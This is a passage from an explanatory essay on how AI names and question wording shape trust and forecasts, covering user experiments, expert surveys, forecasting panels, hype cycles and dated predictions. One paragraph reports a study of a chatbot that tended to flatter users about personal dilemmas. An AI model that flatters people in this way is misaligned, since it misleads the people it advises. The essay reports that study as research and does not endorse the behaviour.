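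The effects on behaviour have been smaller for chatbots. Chen and colleagues repeated their experiment nine months later with 604 new participants, who also answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional language model called Theta. People gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, and the video they had watched made almost no difference. The rate was 77% among those who had seen the companion video and 76% among those who had seen no video.

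The machine video made people more careful in one respect. When Theta's explanation contradicted itself, people who had watched that video agreed with it 57% of the time, compared with 62% across all the groups. A plain description may help people notice a visible fault.

Warnings can also affect opinions more than behaviour. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to flatter them. A label saying they were talking to an AI did not significantly change how they saw it. Two warnings that were more explicit reduced trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally considered small. The warnings had little effect on how much the chatbot's advice swayed people. The experiment tested warnings, not capability labels, but it gives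 little reason to expect that a more modest name would protect users from bad advice.

### Whether experience corrects the belief

Singer and Jenness predicted that driving the car would bring the two groups' expectations closer together. It did on the collision questions, where the groups differed on all eight before the drive but on only three afterwards. The gap narrowed mainly because the DriveAssist drivers became more confident on five of the questions, while the AutonoDrive drivers' answers hardly changed.

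Experience with the system made some beliefs less accurate. The share of DriveAssist drivers who wrongly expected it to slow down for a tight bend rose from 27% to 62%. Other differences between the groups persisted after the drive, when 84% of the DriveAssist group but only 44% of the AutonoDrive group knew that the system did not respond to cars alongside.

An earlier study by Beggiato and Krems, which Singer and Jenness summarise, had a more encouraging result. In 2013 they gave 51 people different descriptions of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. Over three simulator drives in six weeks, the groups' beliefs about the system became more accurate. People whose description had left out the system's problems started with high trust but ended with less than anyone else. A company that inflates its description of a system may therefore end up less trusted.

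The two studies' results may differ because their drivers encountered different situations. The AAA participants drove for about 35 minutes on a quiet motorway, where the system had few chances to fail. Beggiato and colleagues found in 2015, after ten drives per person, that people tended to forget limitations they had learned about but never experienced. People correct an inflated belief when they see the system fail, but a run of easy successes can strengthen it.

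Evidence on the effect of using a chatbot is mixed. Among people who watched the companion video, those who used Theta before rating language models rated the models' cognitive capacities at 5.4, compared with 5.8 for those who rated them first. There was a similar drop among people who watched the tool video. But there was no significant drop across all the groups combined, and Theta was an unusually bad chatbot, with half its answers wrong and half its explanations inconsistent. A better one might not have lowered the ratings.

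Wider familiarity with AI did not remove the effect of the companion video either. Average ratings of cognitive capacities fell from 5.6 to 5.2 between November 2024 and August 2025, but the video raised ratings by about as much in the second sample as in the first.

### "Reasoning", "thinking" and "agent"

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that gives people the same chatbot but tells only half of them that it is a "reasoning model" or an "agent", two of the newer labels. Recent studies have instead varied what users see or what they learn about the system's abilities.

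*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) reports that showing people an AI's reasoning makes them trust it more and rely less on knowledge that only they have. The reasoning text came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the researchers had a language model shorten it. For the longer version, they asked for three first-person reasons that read as if the writer were "figuring things out in the moment". Participants were therefore responding to persuasive writing, and they might have trusted it just as much under the heading "explanation".

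*Watching AI Think* (2026) varied the "thinking" that a chatbot displayed to people seeking help. In their comments, participants described the chatbot's abilities and goodwill differently depending on what this text contained. The researchers note in a footnote that neither "thinking" nor "reasoning" implies human-like logic, but ordinary users who see such a display are unlikely to come across a footnote like this.

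The closest work on the label "agent" is *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), which describes an imaginary assistant called Corion. One experiment varied how autonomous Corion was, and another varied whether it was sentient, meaning able to have feelings. The researchers then asked participants about Corion's mind, the threat it posed and their support for banning advanced AI. This method is useful for studying reactions to autonomy, but participants learned something about Corion from its description, while a person who reads "agent" on a product page may learn very little about the product.

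These experiments didn't test "AGI" or "proto-AGI" either. Those labels may have the same effect as "artificial intelligence", which made systems sound competent without increasing people's trust in them, but this is a guess.

### From cars to chatbots

The car studies give some reason to expect that a bold name will raise people's expectations of a chatbot, but they are much less informative about the size of the effect. A Level 2 system does a few fixed jobs, and its manual specifies where the driver's hands belong, so a researcher can mark a belief as wrong. Beliefs about a chatbot are harder to mark because it can attempt almost any task that involves text, and its results change from one version to the next. Two users with different expectations may both be right about the tasks they have in mind.

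People also have more experience with chatbots than the drivers in the AAA study had with Level 2 systems, which were new to all of them. Many people now try a chatbot before they read much about it. A name may therefore matter less for a familiar chatbot than for a new kind of product that buyers have to judge from a description, such as an agent that handles a company's invoices. No experiment has yet compared the two.

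Using a chatbot may not correct false beliefs about it. A driver can usually see when a car drifts out of its lane, but Chen and colleagues chose questions that few people could answer unaided. Their participants agreed with Theta 80% of the time when it was wrong and 71% when it was right, a difference that was not statistically significant. They responded much more to contradictions, which reduced agreement from 85% to 62%. If a chatbot's mistakes are fluent and consistent, a user with inflated expectations can use it for a long time without finding a reason to lower them.

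## How far does the wording of a question move a forecast?

Many people in those experiments had only a name or a short description to go on. Wording can also matter with AI researchers and experienced forecasters, though it ought to influence them less because they know more and usually get a written definition of the event they are forecasting. AI researchers have given dates decades apart for two events that sound almost the same, and in 2025 the organisers of an expert panel reported its answers as if they had asked a different question.

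### Every task or every occupation

The main evidence comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. About 15% of those the team contacted in October 2023 took part.

Grace and colleagues asked two groups of respondents, in different words, when machines would outperform people at all kinds of work. One group forecast "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other forecast "full automation of labor" (FAOL), the point at which unaided machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers told both groups to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on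 a jury, and to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

The combined answers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) an even chance of arriving by 2047 and full automation of labor (FAOL) an even chance by 2116. Two earlier surveys had found similar gaps.

| Survey | HLMI, 10% chance by | HLMI, 50% chance by | FAOL, 10% chance by | FAOL, 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
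| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

Respondents' even-chance date for full automation of labor (FAOL) was 69 years later than their date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). This is odd, because if machines can do every task, it is hard to see which occupation would still be beyond them. FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI, or at most a little later. News had a much smaller effect than the choice of question. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the even-chance date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. In 2023, the 10% dates for HLMI and FAOL were only ten years apart, so the choice of question affected them much less than the even-chance dates.

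The gap may not be entirely a framing effect, which is a change in answers caused by rewording a question without changing what it asks. Grace and colleagues are not sure that their two questions asked the same thing. It is debatable whether an occupation is just a set of tasks, since a nurse's job might involve more than the separate tasks a nurse performs. Also, only the HLMI group had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so some of the FAOL group may have allowed for a war or another catastrophe. That could account for some of the delay, though probably not for decades of it unless many respondents thought a long disruption likely.

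The FAOL group also answered other questions first. They forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated, most often one in the "Computer and Mathematical" category, which includes their own work. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for automating all jobs.

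Finally, respondents may have read the definitions differently from how the researchers meant them. When Grace and colleagues tested the questions, it seemed possible that people thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or took FAOL to require that employers actually use the machines. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for the American research organisation RAND, makes the second mistake. It describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment, which the survey had told respondents to ignore. In one place it also defines HLMI as carrying out most professions as well as a typical human, which is a definition from an older survey. Language models wrote most of the report's first draft and RAND researchers checked it, so the error may be weak evidence of how people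 read the question, although several reviewers missed it.

Respondents were randomly assigned a set of questions, so differences between the sets must have produced most of the 69-year gap. Nobody knows how much of it came from the words "task" and "occupation" and how much from the instructions and the preceding questions.

### A year or a probability

A second experiment in the survey isolates the framing better because the definition stayed the same. Half the people who forecast HLMI estimated how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of it. The other half estimated how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years.

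People asked to name a year gave HLMI an even chance within 17 years, or by about 2040, while for those asked to name a probability it was 34 years, or by about 2057. The earlier surveys found a difference in the same direction. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight.

A list that runs to 40 years may suggest to respondents that 40 years is a reasonable time to wait, but this is a guess. A journalist who had seen only one half of the sample could have reported that researchers expected HLMI around 2040 or around 2057, depending on the half, and would have quoted the definition correctly in either case.

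Researchers' expectations moved closer to the present in a year, whichever format is used for the comparison. Even the slower figure, 34 years, was shorter than the 37 years that the 2022 survey found with both formats combined.

### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent gave only three pairs of years and probabilities, so the researchers fitted a curve called a gamma distribution to each person's three points. The curve starts at zero today and climbs towards 100%, and two adjustable numbers set how quickly it rises and how the rise is spread over time. The researchers then averaged everyone's curves, year by year. The 2047 date is when the average curve reaches 50%.

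Suppose we average the forecast curves of two researchers, a bullish one who gives HLMI an even chance within 10 years and a doubtful one who gives it an even chance within 100. In the simplest kind of gamma curve, the chance that the event has happened after *t* years is 1 - 2^(-*t*/*m*), where *m* is the number of years to an even chance. After 26 years, the bullish researcher's curve has reached 84% and the doubtful researcher's 16%, so the average is 50%. The combined forecast is therefore 26 years, which is not close to either researcher's estimate. Averaging the two estimates directly would have given 55 years.

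A forecast of "50% by 2047" does not mean that the typical respondent chose 2047, or that half of the respondents expected HLMI by then. Similarly, the 10% chance by 2027 could have come from a small group who thought HLMI very likely by that year and a large group who thought it almost impossible.

The method also can't represent a 30% chance that HLMI will never be possible, because every gamma curve eventually reaches 100%. When respondents wrote "never" or "infinity", Grace and colleagues entered 100 million years, and they found that the exact figure made no difference to the results. The forecasts still have some value, but their dates depend on several choices besides the definition.

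### When the wording matters less

Some changes in wording had almost no effect. Grace and colleagues asked how much society should prioritise research on AI safety, and gave some respondents an additional example about bias in AI models. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly (p = 0.56).

They also asked about human extinction, or an equally permanent loss of power, in three ways. The median answer was 5% when the question was about AI advances in general, with or without a 100-year limit, and 10% when it specified that the cause would be people's inability to control advanced AI. The general question covers that cause and every other, so its answer should have been at least as high, but this difference is modest compared with one of 69 years.

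The opposite extreme comes from a Forecasting Research Institute study of college graduates, whose figures Bouchard (2025) gives in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. The graduates' median estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 was 5% when they answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw the odds of rare events, such as being struck by lightning. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers' training might protect them from an effect of that size, but they did not test this.

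### What the panel's 23% measured

The same institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, and "superforecasters", who have unusually good records on short-term questions. As Wladawsky-Berger (2025) explains, the panel is meant to replace vague claims about AGI with questions whose answers can eventually be checked, such as when self-driving cars will account for 20% of American ride-hailing trips.

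The panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), also included a much broader question, which described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer by itself. According to the report, the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world would most closely match this scenario.

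The experts were asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030 (LEAP is the panel's acronym), so they forecast a share of panelists, not the probability of a scenario. The report's main text presented their forecasts for the "rapid" scenario as the probability that progress would be rapid, and a footnote described them as the probability that panelists would choose "rapid". A careful person could give a different number for each of these three quantities. Bouchard noticed the problem, and the forum writer titotal worked out why it matters.

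Suppose an expert believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects the panel to choose "rapid" 90% of the time if progress is rapid, and 20% of the time if it isn't. The panel then has about a 21% chance (0.23 × 0.90) of choosing "rapid" correctly and about a 15% chance (0.77 × 0.20) of choosing it wrongly, so she should answer that it has a 36% chance of choosing "rapid". Reporting that answer as her belief about AI would overstate her belief by 13 points. Even if the panel didn't lean towards "rapid" and erred 10% of the time in either direction, her answer should be 28%, which is still higher than her belief.

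We can also work backwards from the 23% that the institute published. If all the experts answered correctly and made the 90% and 20% assumptions, an average answer of 23% would mean that they believed the chance of rapid progress was only about 4%. If the panel erred 10% of the time either way, it would mean about 16%. These assumptions are only illustrations, but without them we can infer little from the published number.

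When the question asks for the share of panelists who will choose "rapid", an expert's best answer also depends on the scoring rule. Suppose 90% of panelists would choose "rapid" after rapid progress and 20% after anything slower. The institute scores the squared error, which penalizes large misses heavily, so the expert should give the average of the two results weighted by their probabilities, which is 36% again. If the institute scored the absolute error, she should give the likelier result, 20%. As titotal remarks, few people will do this calculation in the middle of a long survey.

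Many respondents quite likely misread the question. With the scenario descriptions, it ran to three and a half pages, and it didn't end with a reminder of what they were supposed to forecast. At least one superforecaster later said that he had misread it. If most experts made the same mistake and gave their own probability of rapid progress, the original sentence in the report was roughly right by accident. Nobody knows how many did, so we can't infer from the 23% how likely the experts thought rapid progress was.

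### The correction and the defence

The institute corrected the report within weeks to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that AI most closely matches the rapid scenario. It made the same change in its online announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

It also defended the design by arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, which would leave a direct question about AI progress without an agreed answer. Anyone can count panelists' votes, so the institute can score the experts and reward accuracy. Ezra Karger, who leads the project, added that the question separates a stubborn expert's own view from his forecast of what his peers will say. He also pointed out that the report's five main findings each had several pieces of evidence behind them, and that this error did not affect them much.

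These are good reasons to ask about the panel's votes, but not to leave out the direct question. titotal suggests asking experts for their own probability of each scenario, and then for a forecast of the panel's votes that the institute can score. The second answer would show how much each expert trusts the panel. titotal accepts that the error doesn't undermine the report as a whole, but the question was one of only a few about AI progress in general, and its result was among the most likely to be quoted on its own.

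In February 2026, Good Judgment also objected to how the panel's views were summarized. It argued in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (Good Judgment, 2026) that "bullish" was the wrong word for superforecasters' views on when AI would beat them at forecasting, and that the institute's full report was more nuanced than its blog post. Good Judgment promotes human superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in that question. But as with the complaint about the 23%, the problem was in a short summary of a longer and more careful document.

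### How slow is "slow"?

The correction does not deal with Bouchard's original objection, which was that even the least ambitious option the institute offered for 2030 was ambitious. In that "slow" scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and can make a three-minute song as good as a major label's. Household robots can make coffee and unload a dishwasher in some homes, although slowly and with occasional help. Bouchard considers this "either nearly AGI or AGI outright" and puts the chance of it by the end of 2030 at well under 1 in 1,000.

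Respondents may treat the lowest option as the minimum they should expect. When an institute uses "slow" as a capability label for a world with robots that unload dishwashers, it suggests that anything less would be surprising, and an expert who expected less may raise her forecast. Bouchard would have made the lowest option a future in which AI stagnates or improves only modestly.

Connacher Murphy, a co-author of the report, replied that respondents had to pick the scenario that matched best, so "slow" also covered anything slower. He wrote that the question was not meant to capture extreme outcomes and that other questions in the survey covered a wider range. Some panelists had made the opposite complaint, that the slow scenario had already come true.

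Bouchard's estimate of 1 in 1,000 looks much too low, at least for software. The research group METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Sarma and colleagues, METR estimated in December 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 completed tasks of nearly five hours half the time. The slow scenario requires roughly eight hours within five years. For a reliable household robot, however, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus in late 2025 was mid-2032.

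But the objection about wording doesn't depend on whether the scenario comes true, since respondents could be led by a word and still make a good forecast. All the panelists saw the same set of options, so the institute would have to give some of them a different set to find out whether "slow" influenced them. Bouchard also overstates the case by attributing the gap between HLMI and FAOL to essentially changing one word. Grace and colleagues had listed several other differences between those questions, and Murphy was right that equating tasks with occupations is open to dispute.

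### AGI by 2050

In its survey of April and May 2026, the panel forecast AGI by name. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) sets strict criteria for the term. The system must be commercially available and cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must do at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks better than a professional who outperforms 90% of colleagues.

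The institute again asked about the panel's future opinion, but this time it asked for a real probability, the chance that before 2100 more than half of the panelists will agree that such a system exists. The median expert said 80%. If this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

A reader could easily take this to mean that experts see an even chance of AGI by 2050. But the 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives this century. Half of 80% is 40%, so the chance by 2050 is roughly 40%, and the chance by 2065 is about 60%. An even chance comes somewhere in the later 2050s. (This is approximate, because the 80% and the dates are medians that may come from different people.)

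The definition also changes within the institute's post. A footnote summarises AGI as a system that beats "top human performance" on the "vast majority" of non-physical work tasks. Top human performance is a higher standard than beating 90% of professionals, but a system could meet the footnote's definition without covering whole occupations that the full criteria include.

The three-year gap between this 2050 and the 2047 for HLMI does not show that experts changed their minds. HLMI has the earlier date even though it is the harder target, since it covers physical tasks and requires machines to be cheaper than people. The two questions also had different respondents, and the HLMI question had no condition attached and did not depend on a vote.

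If people decide whether AGI has arrived, the question doesn't need a perfect definition, but the result depends on who decides. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that forecasters in an earlier tournament had to estimate when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed. To answer well, they had to form a view of Bostrom as well as of AI. The median superforecaster gave a 1% chance that he would affirm it by 2030 and a 20.5% chance by 2050.

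### A forecast that events could check

In the same survey, the panel forecast the longest time horizon any model would reach at an 80% success rate by the end of 2026. On April 20, when the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5, and the median member of the public 3.

On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That result already exceeded the public's forecast for the whole year and nearly matched the experts'. The panel also expected models to take much longer to reach eight hours at the same success rate, with median forecasts of 2030 for the experts, 2028 for the superforecasters and 2037 for the public.

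Asking a precise question exposed a probable error in under three weeks, so these forecasters could revise their views, though it did not make their forecasts accurate. If the AGI forecast of 2050 is badly wrong, the panelists may not learn it for decades, and some of them will then argue about whether a system outperforms the right people in every occupation. But far more people want to know about AGI than about the time horizon of software tasks, and a forecaster who answers only checkable questions will leave theirs unanswered.

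### Two definitions on Metaculus

Metaculus, where anyone can submit forecasts, replaces the label "AGI" with a list of tests in its questions about general AI, so in principle nobody has to vote on whether AGI has arrived. The easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), lists tests that should all be easy for a typical graduate. A single system must pass a modest form of the Turing test, once used for the Loebner Silver Prize. It must also do as well as the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from pictures of the pages. Another test involves the 1980s video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

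The harder question drops the word "weakly" and sets tests that some humans, but not necessarily all, can pass. Another prediction site, Manifold, has a copy of the question titled *When will the first general AI system be devised*. It requires a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose the machine and can send it images and sound as well as text. The system must also meet a robotics requirement.

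| Date of forecast | Median for "weakly general" AI | Median for "general" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Between July and October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Metaculus listed both questions as still open on the last of these dates. The forecast for weakly general AI did not move steadily between the two dates in the table. At one point the Metaculus median was June 2028, eight months later than the first figure and nine months later than the second. In the latest figures, the forecasts for the two questions are about three years apart, a much smaller gap than the one between HLMI and FAOL, though the two pairs of forecasts came from different groups of people.

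Reports of a forecast tend to repeat the question's label and leave out its criteria. In 2023 The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Metaculus was predicting "a weak human-like AI in January 2026". The criteria were an exam, a modest Turing test and an old video game, which hardly add up to a human-like system. The question was still open after January 2026.

That could mean AI progressed more slowly than forecasters expected, but a fixed list of tests can also delay a question's resolution for reasons that have little to do with general ability. On Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet on no because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the rule that one unified system must pass every test. A company has little reason to test its best model on a forty-year-old game. Forecasters therefore have to predict both what AI will be able to do and whether anyone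 will bother to demonstrate it.

In 2026, it was correct to report either that forecasters expected "general AI" in 2030 or that experts expected "AGI" in 2050. The two forecasts came from different groups, used different criteria and combined answers in different ways, and a headline giving either date would leave this out.

### What definitions leave unexplained

Sarma and colleagues conclude that unclear definitions cause some, but not all, of the disagreement about AGI. They distinguish between when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that developed it), when it becomes part of widely used products, and when it measurably affects the economy or security. So a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

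They also observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. In the 2025 panel, for example, all the experts received the same question about whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less. The phrase "substantially help" is open to some interpretation, but surely not enough to explain a gap of 50 points. Across all the questions, Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty.

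The RAND conclusion is a judgement based on a review of other people's forecasts, so it doesn't tell us how much of the disagreement would disappear if everyone used one definition. But it fits the survey results well. Definitions strongly affect how far away the forecast date is but have much less effect on which way it moves over time. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast for HLMI moved 13 years closer and the one for FAOL moved 48 years closer. Metaculus forecasts have also moved much closer since 2020.

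### Would another name change the forecast?

These results don't show that marketing terms bias forecasters. The largest gap was between HLMI and FAOL, two survey terms that no company uses in marketing, and the definitions, instructions and preceding questions differed along with the names. The panel's AGI question had a famous name and strict criteria, but no panelists received the same criteria under a different name.

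The institute could easily test the label's effect directly by giving all its panelists the same criteria, headed "AGI" for a randomly chosen half and McDermott's "G0034" for the rest. No such experiment is known. Murphy said in November 2025 that the panel was including tests of framing and would publish more about them, though he did not say whether any would vary the label.

Using the term "AGI" in a question could make forecasts either earlier or later. A forecaster who has read a year of announcements that AGI is here may give an earlier date than the question's criteria justify. Another, who thinks AGI means a machine that surpasses everybody at everything, may skim the criteria and give a date that is too late. If a panel includes both kinds of forecaster, their errors could cancel out in the median, and the label would seem to have no effect even though many of them had misread the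 question because of it.

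## Have bold claims about AI been worse guides than cautious ones?

Forecasters have to decide how much weight to give AI companies' claims about their own progress. Many people discount these claims heavily because AI has already been through several rounds of excitement and disappointment. The best-known model of this pattern is the "hype cycle", a curve that the research firm Gartner popularised. On the curve, expectations of a new technology rise to a peak, fall into a "trough of disillusionment", and recover as people find out what the technology is good for.

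This single curve combines the attention a technology gets, the money people invest in it, and what it can do. These have often moved separately in the history of AI, so the mood of the moment doesn't reliably show whether to believe a bold claim.

### Three earlier disappointments

In July 1958 the US Navy showed reporters the perceptron, a simple neural network devised by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. After fifty trials, a computer running it learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The perceptron got far more attention than its abilities justified. Yet the same story predicted that later perceptrons would recognise people and translate speech instantly, and neural networks now do both. The prediction had no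 date, so nobody could say when it had failed, and it took more than half a century to come true.

In a 1973 assessment commissioned by Britain's Science Research Council, the applied mathematician James Lighthill concluded that no part of AI had had the major impact its researchers had promised. One reason was that the number of possibilities a program has to search grows explosively with the size of the problem, so methods that worked on toy examples failed on real ones. The criticism was fair, and British funding shrank to a few universities, but the programs had not got worse. That same year, researchers in Edinburgh had a robot, Freddy, that could pick the parts of a toy car out of a heap and assemble them.

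Expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, had real commercial success before the bust of the late 1980s. One of them, XCON, chose the components for each customer's order at the Digital Equipment Corporation, which credited it with saving tens of millions of dollars a year. Other companies rushed to buy similar systems, but many proved expensive to maintain, and in 1987 the market for the specialised computers that ran them collapsed. The price of expert-system companies was a poor guide to progress elsewhere in AI, where neural networks were improving. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained one to read handwritten postcodes.

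### Tests of Gartner's curve

Gartner publishes charts that place dozens of technologies on the curve, so researchers can check its placements. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, combined its charts for the energy industry from 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies. For three of these (tidal power, solar panels, and power stations that turn coal into gas before burning it), they compared Gartner's placements with counts of news articles and internet searches. They strongly criticised Gartner's method and urged the company to base the curve on an explicit mathematical model. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for the cycle in Gartner's own databases and also found inconsistencies.

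The investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's charts of emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016 for *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). Mullany concluded that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle", in a passage quoted in *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation*. On this account, people think it does because they remember the technologies that were overhyped and then succeeded, which make a good story.

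The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) extended Mullany's work with rough estimates. Perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole sequence of innovation, excitement, despondency and widespread adoption, as railways and the internet did. Cloud computing spread without a bust, while carbon nanotubes lost their early excitement and have not recovered. About six in ten technologies that reach the despondency stage do not recover. The two estimates imply that only about half of all technologies reach that stage.

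These figures are uncertain, because Gartner's placements are matters of judgement and a technology still in the trough may yet recover. But they are enough to undermine the popular arguments that disappointment shows a technology is about to recover and that excitement shows a crash is coming.

Generative AI is a good example of how little the curve reveals about capability. Gartner had put it in the trough by August 2025, according to BigDATAwire (2025). At the time, models were solving fewer than 10% of the problems in the hardest part of FrontierMath, and thirteen months later Astra solved 97.6%. Gartner may still have been right about the mood, since many companies were finding that a model alone did not bring them much value.

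### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

The Nasdaq Composite, an American share index dominated by technology companies, reached a record on October 6, 2026. On November 5 it entered a "correction", a fall of at least 10% from its peak (Stanciuc, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). An index of chip companies dropped by as much as 11.2% that day. The selling went on for weeks, and on November 25 the Nasdaq 100, which covers the largest companies on the exchange, lost more than 4% (The Irish Times, *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks*, 2026).

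Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) lists the main reasons investors gave for the fall in tech stocks: fears that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the building of data centres, higher interest rates, and doubts about the return on the enormous sums already spent. None of these reasons was that AI systems had turned out to be less capable. One fund manager said that the market was moving "from the promise of AI to the price of AI", but also that AI would certainly transform the world.

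Capability went on rising in the same weeks. In November, new models from Google and Anthropic joined Astra near the top of ARC-AGI-3. (OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem is more impressive but does not count here, because it came out four weeks before shares peaked.)

OpenAI ended November with about $50 billion in annualised revenue, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal target, according to media reports cited in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Customers had shown little excitement about its latest model, GPT-6.2. The weak sales are decent evidence that some profit forecasts were too high. They are much weaker evidence that capability labels were inflated, because a model can get better at mathematics without attracting new customers. Share prices are a poor measure of what the systems can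 do, whether they rise or fall, since they had also risen for reasons that had little to do with test results.

### Dated claims and their outcomes

A fairer test is to compare claims with what happened. The table includes only claims that a named person or group made in public before the outcome, that had a date or number attached, and that events had settled by early December 2026. The cases are famous and deliberately include errors on both sides, so they show how each kind of claim can fail, but not which kind fails more often.

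| Who | Claim or forecast | Made in | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, AI pioneers | A computer will be world chess champion within ten years | 1958 | A computer first beat the champion in a match in 1997 |
| Elon Musk, head of Tesla | Over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | 2019 | None that year; a small service began in 2025 |
| Elon Musk | AI probably smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025 | 2024 | In 2026 a leading model still scored 0.43% on games that ordinary people can learn |
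| AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues | Even chance within 27 years that AI can solve a problem of Millennium Prize rank | 2023 | Solved in under three years |
| Experts surveyed by Murphy and colleagues | AI will score 75% on the three easier tiers of FrontierMath by 2030 (median) | 2025 | 97.6% on the harder fourth tier in 2026 |

The bold and cautious claims were both wrong by a wide margin, and the cautious ones were wrong on more than one question. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more on the easier tiers of FrontierMath by 2030, and the public, which expected 50%, was further off than the experts.

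A missed forecast date is weaker evidence against a technology than it may seem. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the Phoenix area in 2020, the year for which Musk had predicted a million robotaxis. By 2025 it was providing hundreds of thousands of paid trips a week. Someone who heard Musk's claim and concluded that driverless taxis were a fantasy would also have been wrong.

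The cases also differ in what had to happen for the claim to come true. A million robotaxis need factories, permits, insurance and the ability to drive among unpredictable people, while a proof needs only computing power and a way to check the result. Bold claims may therefore do badly in the physical world and cautious ones in mathematics, but Simon and Newell's prediction about chess was 29 years off even though chess doesn't need factories either.

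Many of the best-known statements about AI don't appear in the table because nobody can score them as right or wrong. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that AGI "could come as early as 2026", which would not be proved wrong if AGI failed to arrive that year. On the cautious side, LeCun said that researchers would not reach human-level AI just by scaling up language models, and more than three-quarters of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Neither claim has a date, and people could argue forever about whether a new system is merely a scaled-up old one. A list of checkable claims is therefore a little unfair to people like Musk, who commit to a year, because it omits vaguer claims.

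### The Millennium Prize forecasts

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one when OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on September 8, 2026. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that the equations describing how fluids move can break down in a finite time, which had been an open question for roughly 90 years. The work took about 10,000 AI agents 88 hours, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026). Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) described the result as "not without controversy". The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster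 and a colleague at Anthropic, which OpenAI denies having seen. The dispute over credit has little effect on the forecasts, because Buckmaster's work also relied heavily on AI.

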